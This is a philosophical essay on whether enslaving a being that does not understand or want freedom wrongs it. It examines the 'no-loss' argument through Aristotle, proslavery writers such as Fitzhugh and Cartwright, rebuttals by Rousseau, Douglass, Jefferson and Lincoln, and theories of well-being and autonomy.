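# Is it wrong to enslave a being that does not understand or want freedom?

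## What exactly is in dispute?

Slavery is the practice of holding a being as property. Nearly everyone now condemns it, and the usual explanation of why it is wrong starts from the fact that enslaved people want to run their own lives and a master stops them. That explanation fits most of the history of slavery, but it fits less well when a being has no wish to be free or does not know what freedom is. Defenders of slavery have long appealed to such cases, most famously Aristotle in his account of the "natural slave". Philosophers with no sympathy for slavery face the same difficulty when they write about infants, people with profound cognitive disabilities, and animals.

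The argument at the centre of the dispute is the no-loss defence:

1. Enslaving a being wrongs it only if enslavement takes away something the being wants or values.
2. A being that does not understand freedom can neither want nor value it.
3. So enslaving a being that does not understand freedom does it no wrong.

A being with no notion of freedom may still want food, warmth, company and an end to pain, and slaveholders have generally denied their slaves some of these as well. At most, then, the argument defends ownership that does not frustrate the being's other wants, and it does not extend to plantation slavery. We can still assume a kind owner for the sake of argument, because this isolates the question of whether owning a being is wrong even without hunger or beatings.

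The words "does it no wrong" also need care, because a person can act wrongly without wronging the being they act on. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might carry over into their treatment of human beings. On that view, a man who beats his dog acts wrongly but does not wrong the dog. The no-loss defence concerns whether the slave is wronged, so its supporters can admit that slaveholding corrupts masters and still insist that it does not wrong this particular slave.

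The closest thing to a worked-out version of premise 1 is in Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), which is about what a being must be like to have a right to life. Tooley proposed that "A has a right to X" means roughly that if A desires X, others have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) not to deprive A of it. His evidence was that if someone asks you to destroy something he owns, you don't violate his rights by doing so. He then added that A must also be a subject of experiences and capable of desiring X. On this account, a newborn has no right to life, because it has no concept of itself as a continuing subject and so cannot desire to go on existing. Replacing "life" with "freedom" in this argument gives the no-loss defence.

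Tooley did not make that substitution. He thought most people would accept that it is wrong to enslave an organism that has experiences, can think and use language, and has harmed no one. This principle does not require that the organism want to be free. But it gives only a sufficient condition, so it protects a contented slave who meets it and leaves open whether a baby or a horse may be enslaved. Tooley also allowed that people keep a right to something they do not presently desire when they are emotionally disturbed or temporarily unconscious, or when conditioning or indoctrination has distorted their desires. So even a theory that ties rights to desires can protect a slave whose upbringing taught her to love her master. That exception still needs an explanation, though, because nothing in her present desires supports it.

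### The two replies

Some critics reject premise 1 and hold the desire-independence claim, that enslavement can wrong a being whether or not it wants to be free. The most natural defence of this claim is that people can lose things without minding. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, treats an interest as a component of well-being, and wants are an unreliable guide to well-being. People in extreme poverty, for example, might come to believe that their lives are going well while their basic needs go unmet. Cochrane argues that liberty is good in itself for any being able to frame, revise and pursue its own conception of a good life. On this view, a slave who has that ability but wants only to serve has still lost something.

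It does not follow that every being loses something. Cochrane thinks that most animals have only an instrumental interest in liberty, meaning that it is good for them only when it brings other goods, such as relief from suffering. He therefore rejects premise 1 but still comes close to the no-loss defence's conclusion in the case of a well-kept horse. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, a reply to him, argues for a much lower threshold, on which any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty that a right should protect. On a bolder version of the desire-independence claim, enslavement is wrong because of the standing an owner assumes over the being, even if the being fares well and loses nothing.

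The other reply, the non-consent objection, is that even if the premises are true and the being loses nothing by being enslaved, the owner still lacks its permission. The being has not consented, and its inability to refuse cannot count as consent. Similarly, a stranger who lets himself into an empty house, sleeps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it has taken nothing from the householder, but he still had no permission to be there.

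A defender of slavery can reply that nobody needs permission to pick up a stone, because permission matters only where somebody has a claim to waive. The householder has such a claim because the house is hers, but the defender denies that a being with no idea of freedom has any comparable claim over itself. I think this reply shows that the non-consent objection depends on a further argument for why owning this being requires permission at all. Anyone who accepts premise 1 without reservation will say that it doesn't. Even without that further argument, the objection shows that the owner can't treat the absence of protest as agreement.

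The two replies are still separate. People who hold that slavery wrongs even those content with it could disagree about whether a competent adult's free consent would remove the wrong. If no consent would remove it, then the lack of consent is not the main reason slavery is wrong.

### Ownership, forced labour and confinement

The standard definition of slavery comes from the Slavery Convention of 1926 (printed in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*), which defines it as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The legal scholar Allain writes in *Slavery Convention*, a note for the United Nations, that the Supplementary Convention of 1956 and the Statute of the International Criminal Court of 1998 repeat this definition in substance. The words "status or condition" matter because the Convention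 aimed to end slavery in fact as well as in law, and a person can be a slave in a country whose law recognises no slaves.

In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of twenty scholars and campaigners, tried to specify the powers of an owner in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. The basic power is possession, which means controlling a person as one might control a thing. Possession makes the other powers possible, including selling the person, using her, lending her for profit, pledging her as collateral and leaving her to an heir. The network adds that the control must significantly deprive the person of individual liberty and be intended to exploit her, so a parent who decides nearly everything for a toddler is not a slaveholder. The guidelines are a non-binding scholarly recommendation, but they make the short 1926 definition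 easier to apply.

All of these texts refer to "a person", so as law they exclude animals and manufactured beings. The philosophical dispute needs a broader definition, in which enslaving a being means holding it under the kind of powers an owner has over property. By this definition a dog's owner enslaves the dog, which sounds like an accusation but is meant only as a description. Cochrane denies that the use of animals is analogous to human slavery, and the definition should not settle that disagreement either way.

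Forced labour differs from slavery in that its definition depends on the worker's will. The International Labour Organisation's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines it as work or service that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which the person has not volunteered. The European Labour Authority's *Forced labour* explains volunteering as free and informed consent to take a job, together with the freedom to leave it at any time. The 1926 definition of slavery depends only on what the owner does, so a person who gladly obeys an owner may be enslaved without doing any forced labour.

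Slavery and forced labour can also occur separately in ordinary cases. If a master inherits an infant along with its mother, the infant is a slave even though it does no work. A farmer who uses threats to make a labourer bring in one harvest, but cannot sell, lend or keep him, extracts forced labour without owning anyone. Governments also compel work that the 1930 Convention excludes from its definition of forced labour; Allain gives conscription and penal labour as examples.

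Confinement is distinct from both ownership and forced labour. A hospital may quarantine a patient whom it neither owns nor puts to work, and an owner may let a slave walk about the town. The network observes that control does not always require physical restraint, and that withholding someone's identity documents can be one sign of control. The distinction matters because many of the plausible examples in this debate concern confinement or guidance. Nobody objects to a gate at the top of a toddler's stairs, but it would take a further argument to show that the toddler may be owned.

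### Not wanting freedom and not having the idea of it

Premise 2 concerns beings that cannot want freedom because they do not understand it, so the argument as stated does not cover a contented slave, meaning an enslaved person who can understand freedom but does not want it. To include her, a defender has to drop premise 2 and argue from premise 1 alone that taking her freedom does not wrong her because she does not in fact want or value it. She is a better test of premise 1 because a missing concept cannot explain her indifference, and one can at least ask how she came to be indifferent.

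For beings that do lack the concept, much depends on which kind of freedom they are supposed not to understand. Cochrane distinguishes three kinds. Negative liberty is the absence of interference, positive liberty is control over one's own life, and republican liberty is the absence of domination, which means not being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. A dog straining at its lead is most naturally described as wanting to get past the lead, which looks like a desire to be rid of one particular interference. The dog need not be thinking about interference in general, or about an owner who could interfere tomorrow but happens not to. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for positive and republican liberty but much less plausible for negative liberty, because an animal can want to be rid of a particular interference without having the general concept.

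The defender can reply that the dog wants the squirrel and would be just as satisfied if the owner threw it a ball. That may be right, but the dispute is then about what the creature wants rather than which concepts it has, and behaviour alone may not settle it. Tooley saw a related problem with machines. If searching for an electrical outlet were enough for a desire to recharge, his analysis could imply that ordinary machines have rights. He therefore required the being to have experiences, so that only conscious beings have desires in the relevant sense.

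### Consent, assent, dissent and moral status

Consent is an act by which a competent being knowingly gives another a permission that the other would otherwise lack. Being cheerful is therefore not consent, because it is not an act. Signing a document one cannot read is not consent either, because the signer does not know what they are permitting. In medical research, the US health department (HHS) describes informed consent as an active process of sharing information, which presupposes someone able to understand that information.

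Beings that cannot consent can often still assent to what someone does to them, by accepting it, or dissent, by rejecting it. In the US rules for research on children, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2020) defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement to take part, and researchers may not treat a mere failure to object as assent. Rules about research prove nothing about slavery, but this distinction is useful because an owner who points to a being's docility usually hasn't shown that it assents.

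Even real assent applies only to something specific, and so does dissent. A horse that walks willingly into harness accepts the harness, but it has not accepted its owner's power to sell it, because it has no idea what a sale is. Similarly, a child who screams in the bath is objecting to the bath, not to having parents.

Moral status is different from the ability to consent. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Vandals who slash a painting wrong its owner and its public, but someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog itself, if dogs have moral status, as most people think. Many philosophers recognise a highest degree of moral status, called full moral status. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this brings a very strong presumption against interfering with the being, even when the interference does no harm. The presumption can be overridden when a great many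 lives are at stake, and it allows some paternalism. For example, a seven-year-old has full moral status, but her parents may still send her to bed.

If infants have full moral status, there is strong reason to doubt premise 1, because a being could then have a grievance without a loss. People ordinarily grant this status to infants, and to people with severe cognitive impairments who are capable of consciousness, but not to most animals. The Stanford entry concludes that no existing theory fully justifies this pattern. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem mainly to theories that base status on a being's individual attributes, such as its mental capacities. Philosophers have responded by looking for attributes that more human beings share, by granting status "by courtesy" or "by proxy", or by no longer basing status on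 individual attributes. An appeal to moral status is therefore a reasonable reply to the no-loss defence, but it still needs an account of why some beings have full status and others don't.

### Five cases

Five kinds of being test the argument in different places.

| Case | Understands freedom? | Could come to? | Can consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented slave | Yes, or is able to | Yes | Has the capacity; the owner's power may undermine its exercise |
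| Young child | No, or only in part | Yes, by growing up | Not yet; can assent or dissent |
| Adult with a severe lifelong cognitive disability | No, in the hardest cases | No, in those cases | No, in those cases; can often assent or dissent |
| Animal | No, in most species | No, in most species | No; can often assent or dissent |
| Being made to want service | Depends on its design | Depends on its design | Perhaps, if it understands; but its maker chose its wants |

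Two of the rows need qualifying. Many people with cognitive disabilities understand and want freedom, so the third row covers only those who do not and never will. Cochrane leaves open whether great apes, whales and dolphins can reflect on their own ends, but thinks states should give them the benefit of the doubt.

An owner who takes an infant's freedom and keeps it also takes it from the adult the infant becomes, so the no-loss defence must consider more than what the child wants today. That argument does not apply to the disabled adult or the animal. Comparing those two cases is uncomfortable, because anyone who says that a horse may be owned because it lacks the concept of freedom must either say the same of some human beings or find a difference beyond species membership.

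A willing servant, a being made to want to serve, has no desire that conflicts with serving. It may be cleverer than its owner and, like the contented slave, may understand what freedom is and decline it. But indoctrination distorts desires that someone already had or would otherwise have formed. It is hard to say what the willing servant would otherwise have wanted, because it might not have existed without its maker's choice.

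## How has a supposed incapacity for freedom been used to defend slavery?

The best-known historical defences of slavery go further than the no-loss defence. Aristotle, and later the proslavery writers of the American South, held that some people cannot direct their own lives and that a master therefore does them good. The Southern writers also claimed that such people were happy as slaves.

### Aristotle's natural slave

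Aristotle, in *Politics*, comes to slavery by way of household property. Running a household takes tools, and some tools are alive. A slave is a living possession, which the master uses in the business of living much as he uses a bed or a coat. The slave belongs wholly to the master, while the master does not belong to the slave. So far this only describes slavery. Aristotle then asks whether there is anyone for whom the condition is "expedient and right", and he answers that there is. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

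1. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part naturally rules and another obeys, and the arrangement benefits both. The soul rules the body, reason rules the appetites, and tame animals are safer under human rule.
2. Some human beings differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, or an animal from a human being. The best they can do is work with their bodies.
3. So these people, too, are better off under a master.

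Aristotle holds that natural slaves have a defect of reason. A natural slave shares in reason "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it, whereas animals cannot even apprehend it. Later in the same book he writes that the slave has no deliberative faculty at all, meaning no ability to work out what to do, while women have one without authority and children have one that is still immature. In his view, the natural slave can see the sense of an instruction but could not have arrived at it himself, so he gains from a master who does the planning. Because the slave can follow reasoning, Aristotle tells masters to reason with their slaves as well as command them.

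Aristotle claims that the natural slave is not competent to run his own life, not that he has no idea of freedom or does not want it. A man can be eager to run his own life and still do it very badly, so the argument, if it worked, would justify enslaving someone who objected. It also requires that slavery be good for the slave, whereas the no-loss defence requires only that slavery take nothing the slave cares about.

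Aristotle argues that the person who supplies the planning may own the person who needs it because the two have the same interest. He calls the slave "a living but separated part" of the master's body, and holds that what is good for the whole is good for the part. Where the relation is natural, he says, master and slave are even friends. But a slave, unlike a hand, has a life of his own, which can go badly while the master prospers. Aristotle says that abuse of the master's authority injures both of them, yet a master who works one slave to death and buys another loses only the purchase price.

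Aristotle also admits that natural slaves are hard to recognise. He says nature intends slaves to have strong bodies and free people upright ones, but "the opposite often happens", and no one can see the beauty of a soul. He adds that nature intends good parents to have good children but does not always succeed. Captives taken in an unjust war may be slaves by law without being slaves by nature, and where slavery rests only on law and force, master and slave have no common interest. By his own principles, then, some of the slavery around him was wrong, though he does not say how much. Lowe, in *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, thinks Aristotle regarded these mismatches as exceptions and took non-Greeks in general to be natural slaves.

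Some readers even doubt that Aristotle believed the argument. The political scientist Steven B. Smith, writing in Public Seminar, notes that Aristotle was a resident foreigner in Athens, the city that had put Socrates to death, and had reason to be careful. On Smith's reading, Aristotle presents slavery as a debate, raises doubts about every way of identifying a natural slave, and lets his readers conclude that there may be none. The text does contain these doubts, but Aristotle twice concludes that slavery is expedient and right for some people, and the theory that a cautious author hid his real opinion would fit almost any text. Aristotle's admissions make the principle very hard to apply, but he never withdraws it.

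Scholars also disagree about how severe Aristotle thought the defect was. Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* takes him to mean people with an extensive cognitive impairment, often from birth. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle cannot have meant a total lack of independent reason, because that would conflict with what he knew about non-Greek societies, and that his argument requires only a lack of independent practical reason. Either reading creates a problem for the defence. A severe impairment would fit hardly any of the slaves in Athens, who, as Lowe notes, were often skilled craftsmen and sometimes bankers or accountants. But if the impairment is mild enough to fit them, it is much less obvious that they needed someone else to run their lives.

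### Fitzhugh and Cartwright

In the American South before the Civil War, writers based the same kind of argument on race. In *The Universal Law of Slavery*, George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, describes the Black slave as "but a grown up child" whose master stands in the place of a parent or guardian. He declines to offer evidence for this, saying that people who share his opinion of Black people's capacity will agree and that he might argue with the others till doomsday.

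Fitzhugh does give reasons for thinking that freedom would go badly. He claims that Black people do not save for winter or old age, so they would become a burden on society, and that white competitors would outwit them until they gradually died out. This argument is about how people would fare in a market, so it applies to anyone who is poor and bad with money. According to Encyclopedia of Southern Culture's *George Fitzhugh, 1806-1881* (1989), he insisted that all labour had to be enslaved, white labour included. *Sociology for the South*, an article about his 1854 book of that name, quotes his remark that some people "were born with saddles on their backs" and that being ridden does them good. The supposed childishness of Black people was therefore only one of his grounds for slavery, and he could have reached the same conclusion without it.

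Fitzhugh also claimed that the slaves were content. An extract from his 1857 book, in Teaching American History's *Cannibals All*, calls them "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He said that the young and the old did not have to work, and that the men worked no more than about nine hours a day in good weather, with Sundays and holidays off. He added that they could sleep whenever they liked and had nothing to worry about. Here he argues that slaves have liberty, not that they fail to value it. He counts freedom from care as liberty, a definition that would also make a well-fed prisoner free.

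An obvious difficulty with this picture was that slaves kept running away. Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, offered a medical explanation in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, which first appeared in a New Orleans medical journal in May 1851, according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005). He named a new disease, drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway and for madness. He claimed that in most cases slaves ran away because of this disease of the mind, and that masters could almost entirely prevent it. He advised masters to feed, clothe and house their slaves properly and protect them from abuse, but also to keep them submissive, because he believed owners who treated slaves as equals lost them just as cruel owners did. If a slave became sulky, he said, the master should look for the cause and remove it. If there was no cause, he recommended whipping.

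Cartwright's diagnosis is circular because, apart from a spell of sulking, the only sign of the disease is running away, which the disease is supposed to explain. If running away is a symptom and staying is a sign of contentment, nothing a slave did could show that a healthy slave wanted to be free. The treatment is also odd if his theory is true, since he thinks God made Black people submissive but warns that masters must exact awe and reverence from them or they will become ungovernable and run away.

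### Rousseau and Douglass on slavery as the cause

Rousseau had already explained the submissive slave differently in *The Social Contract* (1762). He agreed with Aristotle that some people are born for slavery, but said Aristotle "took the effect for the cause". He argued that the first slaves were not fitted for slavery and had to be forced into it, but that anyone born into slavery grows up fitted for it. Slaves lose everything in their chains, he wrote, even the wish to escape, and come to love their condition as the companions of Ulysses loved being beasts. Philosophers now call a preference of this kind, formed by adjusting to bad options, an adaptive preference.

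Rousseau's point is strong because a visitor who sees only ignorant and docile slaves cannot tell whether they were enslaved because they were like that or became like that because they were enslaved. He would have to look at similar people who had grown up free. Abraham Lincoln, who later became US president, used the same reasoning about political rights in an undated fragment on government. Some people said that others were too ignorant and vicious to share in government, and he replied that "by your system, you would always keep them ignorant, and vicious".

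Cartwright knew this objection and tried to answer it. He had invented a second disease, dysaesthesia aethiopica, for slaves who broke tools, cut up the crop while hoeing it and felt little when beaten. He reports that overseers called it "rascality". Northern doctors blamed such behaviour on slavery's debasing influence on the mind. Cartwright replied that free Black people who had never been slaves had the disease worst of all. This is the right sort of comparison, but he gives no counts, and free Black Americans lived under so many legal restrictions that their condition was poor evidence of what freedom does to people. He also does not seriously consider that people forced to work for nothing might do the work badly on purpose.

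A defender can reply that even if slavery made these people helpless, they are still helpless now and freedom would hurt them. At most, this supports helping them while they learn to manage, which is a reason to end their slavery carefully rather than continue it. The argument does not apply to a slave's newborn child, since slavery has not yet had time to affect the child's mind.

Unlike Rousseau, Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote from experience about how masters made slaves accept slavery. In *The Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass An American Slave* (1845), he writes that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". Douglass says the master has to destroy the slave's power of reason as far as possible, until the slave sees nothing inconsistent in slavery and feels that it is right.

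When Frederick Douglass was a boy, he was sent to live with Hugh Auld in Baltimore, and Auld's wife, Sophia, began teaching him to read. Auld stopped the lessons because, he said, reading would make the boy unmanageable, unfit to be a slave, and unhappy. He would not have needed to forbid them if Douglass had been incapable of learning. Auld was right about the effects of reading. Douglass went on learning from white boys in the street, and what he read about slavery tormented him so much that he sometimes envied other slaves their ignorance. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass*, he recalls that he was about twelve when the thought of being a slave for life began to weigh on him, and that he soon resolved to run away.

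Douglass gives a different account of the holidays that Fitzhugh cites. Masters gave their slaves the days between Christmas and New Year and encouraged them to spend the time drunk. Douglass thought the purpose was to disgust the slaves with freedom by letting them have it only in its worst form. By the end of the week many were almost glad to go back to work, which a visitor might have taken for love of slavery.

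Douglass also explains why so many slaves told visitors they were happy. Colonel Lloyd, who owned so many slaves that he did not know them all by sight, once met one of them on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man did not recognise Lloyd and said no. A few weeks later an overseer had the man chained and sold him to a trader from Georgia. Slaves who knew such stories almost always told strangers that they were content and that their masters were kind. So some of the contentment that white observers reported came from keeping slaves ignorant, and some of it was a lie slaves told to protect themselves.

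Douglass was one man, and an antislavery society published his book, so he is not a neutral witness on how common any of this was. But the argument from the reading lessons depends little on his politics, because it rests on what a slaveholder thought would happen if a slave learned to read.

### What escapes and revolts show

Cartwright predicted that a slave whose master was kind, firm and generous with food would be "spell-bound" and unable to run away. Douglass's life comes close to testing this. In 1835 he was working for William Freeland, whom he calls the best master he ever had until he became his own master. Freeland gave his workers enough food and enough time to eat it. The following year, still on Freeland's farm, Douglass planned an escape with several other men. They meant to take a large canoe up Chesapeake Bay just before Easter, and he forged a written pass for each of them.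 Someone betrayed the plan and they went to jail. Such planning is hard to reconcile with a lack of the deliberative faculty.

The 1850 US census counted 1,011 slaves, out of about 3.2 million, who had fled during the year and not been recaptured. The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimate in *Runaway Slaves* (1999) that more than 50,000 ran away each year. The figures differ so much mainly because many runaways hid nearby for days or weeks and then came back or were caught.

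Even the higher figure is under two per cent of the slave population, but we can learn little from it about how many wanted to escape, though an apologist might infer that the other ninety-eight per cent were satisfied. People weigh a wish to leave against the chances of getting away and what will happen if they fail. *The Barbarism of Slavery*, an antislavery pamphlet, reproduces an advertisement for two dogs that could follow a trail twelve hours after a slave had passed. Running away also usually meant leaving one's family behind. The young Douglass distrusted even the white men who advised him to escape, because he knew that some people encouraged slaves to run and then caught them for the reward.

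Revolts were much rarer in the United States, where slaves were usually outnumbered and outgunned. Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831 killed more than fifty white people before the militia suppressed it. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where slaves were the great majority, a revolt that began in 1791 led to the independent state of Haiti in 1804. Cartwright mentions Haiti as a place that free Black people had ruined. But Haitians had fought for more than a decade to win their freedom, which is evidence against his claim that God designed Black people to kneel.

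This evidence disproves the claims that slaves in general were content and that only illness made them want to leave. It cannot show that no slave was ever content, and some probably were. Rousseau and Douglass are both disputing a factual claim about human slaves, so neither this evidence nor their replies would apply to a being that really could not understand freedom, for reasons unrelated to its treatment.

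### Jefferson and Lincoln on superior intellect

Thomas Jefferson's reply, by contrast, does not depend on the facts about Black people's abilities. The French bishop Henri Grégoire had sent him a book on literature by Black writers, hoping to change his mind about those abilities. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire* (1809), Jefferson said that he would be glad to see his doubts refuted. But "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", he wrote, because Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else's person or property.

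Jefferson kept his doubts about Black people's intelligence. In a letter later that year, printed as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he mocked Grégoire's credulity and hinted that the Black almanac-maker Benjamin Banneker had had help from a neighbour. He also owned slaves until he died. This reflects badly on him, but it doesn't weaken the argument, which he could accept while still believing them less intelligent.

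In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, Lincoln asks why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B can't use the same proof to enslave A. If A argues from colour, that the lighter may enslave the darker, he must be the slave of the first person he meets with fairer skin. If he argues from intellect, he must be the slave of the first person he meets who is cleverer. If he argues that it is simply in his interest, anyone whose interest it is to enslave him has the same right. (The notes are usually dated 1 July 1854, though Lincoln's editors know of no evidence for that date.)

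This argument defeats every rule that lets people enslave those who have less of some quality, since hardly anyone can be sure of having the most. It does not defeat Aristotle's position, because he insists that natural rulers and natural subjects differ in kind rather than in degree. A rule that people who can deliberate may own people who cannot deliberate at all would not let cleverer men enslave the slaveholder. For example, it would not have let Newton enslave Jefferson, since both could deliberate.

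A slaveholder who argues that anyone incapable of freedom may be enslaved would have to apply that rule regardless of race. A stranger could then own the slaveholder's brother after a severe brain injury, or the slaveholder himself if he became demented, and every slave who could plan an escape would have to be freed. The rule is therefore useless as a defence of American slavery, but this doesn't settle whether it is wrong to enslave the people and animals to whom the rule does apply.

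Jefferson's principle that understanding is no measure of rights would also protect people who cannot deliberate, but his example doesn't establish that much. Newton's neighbours were less brilliant than he was but could run their own lives, so one can agree about them and remain undecided about someone who can't deliberate. Lowe addresses that case in his objection to Aristotle. He argues that people who could not deliberate would benefit from competent guardians to look after their welfare, and that a lifetime of forced labour is not guardianship. A need for guidance therefore does not by itself justify ownership. Fitzhugh called the master a guardian, but a guardian normally cannot keep the ward's earnings or sell the ward to pay a debt.

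## Can someone be wronged by losing a freedom they do not want?

A defender of slavery who tries to justify keeping a contented slave can rely only on premise 1 of the no-loss defence, the claim that enslavement wrongs her only if it takes away something she wants or values. One way to test that premise is to ask whether she has lost anything that makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well in this sense.

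### One contented slave and four theories of well-being

Imagine a woman, Marta, who grew up as a slave in a comfortable household and likes her life there. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 her contentment would average 8 for the rest of her life if she stayed a slave, and 6 if her owner freed her, because she would have to find work and worry about the rent. (These numbers, like all the others about Marta, are invented.)

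Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. If Marta has thirty years to live, she gets 240 as a slave, at 8 a year, and 180 if freed, at 6 a year, so on this theory freeing her would harm her. A hedonist may doubt the figures. Perhaps she would spend five unhappy years at 4 while she adjusted to freedom and then twenty-five years at 9, which comes to 245 and would make her slightly better off free. But if her average in freedom would be 6, then on this theory she has no reason to regret being a slave.

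Cochrane uses the film *The Truman Show* to argue against hedonism. Truman Burbank has good friends and a loving wife, and doesn't know that they are actors and that his whole life is a television programme. Cochrane expects most people to agree that Truman should learn the truth for his own sake, even if it makes him less happy, and he takes this to show that liberty matters apart from pleasure. The example is less clear than he suggests. Unlike Marta, who knows that she is a slave, Truman is deceived about his situation, and people may object to the deception more than to the control.

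On a second theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Cochrane's example, which is closer to Marta's case, is a woman who grows up as a slave, learns to think her life worth less than her master's, and overwhelmingly desires to serve him. She gets what she most wants, so on this theory nothing is wrong with her situation. Cochrane thinks most of us would still judge that being free is in her interests, even though liberating her would go against her wishes.

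Wanting to serve someone is different from wanting to be his property, though. If Marta wants to cook for this family and look after their children, she could do the same work as a free employee, and emancipation would frustrate her desire only if the family dismissed her once they had to pay her. If she wanted to be owned, emancipation would frustrate that desire even if they kept her on. An owner who points to his slave's devotion has usually shown only that she wants to serve. This weakens his case for keeping her as a slave, but it doesn't show that slavery makes her worse off, because on a desire theory his power over her is no loss to her if she never minds it.

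Other desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. This helps with the case of a slave who wants to stay because her owner has told her that free people starve. It may not help with Marta's, since she could see the two figures and still reasonably prefer the 8. Information also doesn't always change a desire instilled in childhood. A man may know that spiders are harmless and still want to leave the room. A stricter version counts only desires that the person formed freely. It excludes Marta's wish to serve, because her upbringing gave her little chance to want anything else.

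On the remaining theory, autonomy is good in itself. By autonomy Cochrane means the ability to shape one's own life, which includes being able to reflect on one's desires and change them. He thinks this ability gives people their interest in liberty, and that the trouble with the contented slave's life is that her master limited and determined her ambitions. It doesn't follow that she would be better off free overall. Suppose that running her own life is worth a further amount, *a*, on the same scale. Slavery is then worth 8 to her and freedom 6 + *a*, so freedom is better for her only if *a* is greater than 2.

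Even if *a* is only 1, Marta has lost something. A neighbour who cuts down your apple tree may improve your view by more than the apples were worth, but he has still taken your apples. An owner who says that Marta is better off on balance has given up the claim that she loses nothing by being enslaved. He is now claiming to have compensated her for the loss, and he would need to explain why he was entitled to make that exchange. Some philosophers would refuse to measure autonomy and contentment on the same scale, in which case no amount of comfort could make up for the loss of autonomy.

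Cochrane thinks people are free to choose a life with a good deal of interference, or to hand over some of their decisions, instead of living as independently as possible. A woman who enters a strict convent may therefore lose nothing that matters to her well-being, even though she obeys more rules than Marta does. Marta's case is different because nobody asked her and she cannot leave if she changes her mind.

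A sceptic will ask how the ability to leave benefits someone who will never want to use it. One answer is that nobody can be sure what Marta will want in ten years. That is a good reason to preserve her ability to leave, but it makes liberty valuable as insurance rather than in itself. Anyone who claims that liberty is good in itself has to judge that Marta's life lacks something even if she never changes her mind.

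### Does a theory that requires free desires already value liberty?

Cochrane also presents a dilemma. If a theory counts all of the slave's pleasures or desires, it implies that she has lost nothing, which he finds unbelievable. If it counts only the pleasures of a self-governing person, or only freely chosen desires, it avoids that result, but he thinks it does so by treating liberty as valuable in itself.

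The second half doesn't strictly follow. A theorist can use a condition to decide which desires count without treating the condition as something good. Suppose a man wants to eat some mushrooms because he doesn't know they are poisonous. A theorist who counts only informed desires would ignore this wish because a desire based on a mistake is a poor guide to what is good for him. The theorist need not also hold that knowing about mushrooms makes his life better in itself. A desire theorist could say the same about desires that come from indoctrination.

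He would then have to say what Marta's desire is a poor guide to. It is a good guide to her own contentment, since her wish to stay leads her to the 8 rather than the 6. He might say it is a poor guide to what she would have wanted if she had grown up free. But he then has to explain why those desires should have authority over the ones she has, and it is hard to do so without saying that people should choose their own aims. If he says that, he is close to agreeing with Cochrane.

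The argument has a bigger gap, however, because being free while forming desires is different from being free to live as one likes afterwards. A woman might grow up free and at thirty, after long thought, come to want only to serve a particular master. If he enslaves her, she has as little liberty as Marta, even though she formed her desire freely. On a theory that counts only freely formed desires, she loses nothing. So a theorist who makes Cochrane's amendment concedes at most that liberty matters while people are working out what they want, and an owner may take an adult's liberty long after that.

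Setting aside Marta's wish to serve also doesn't give her a wish to be free. Her remaining desires are for ordinary things like food, company and rest, which her owner provides. To find a loss, the theorist has to ask what she would have wanted after a free upbringing. Most people would probably have wanted to run their own lives, but if Marta would have chosen service anyway, this theory still doesn't imply that slavery harms her.

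It is also unclear whether the good in question is liberty. Sneddon (2001) argues in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* that freedom is only a means to autonomy, and that the word "autonomy" has more than one meaning. Shallow autonomy is making autonomous choices, which Sneddon explains in terms of desires about desires. Someone who wants coffee may also want to want it, and if she acts on both desires, her choice is autonomous. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which belongs to a whole person and her life rather than to a single choice.

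Marta may be glad that she wants to serve. If so, her daily choices could be autonomous in the shallow sense even though somebody else runs her life. Sneddon holds that when shallow and deep autonomy conflict, it can be right to limit the shallow kind for the sake of the deep. On this account, Marta's lack of freedom matters because it keeps her from ruling herself. This differs from Cochrane's claim that liberty is good in itself, but it still implies that she has lost something, though she doesn't feel the loss.

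The dilemma is therefore better as a challenge than as a proof. Anyone who thinks that upbringing can discredit a desire needs to explain why, and autonomy is the most natural explanation. But the dilemma doesn't challenge someone who accepts that Marta has lost nothing. Cochrane replies to that person that most people think she has lost something.

### Giving up the wish to be free

Marta can lack freedom even if she is as free as she wants to be, so a slaveholder would be mistaken to argue that she has no lack of freedom to complain of. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, explained why when he corrected his own earlier account. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he had suggested that freedom is the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he pointed out that people could then become freer by getting rid of their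 desires, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them.

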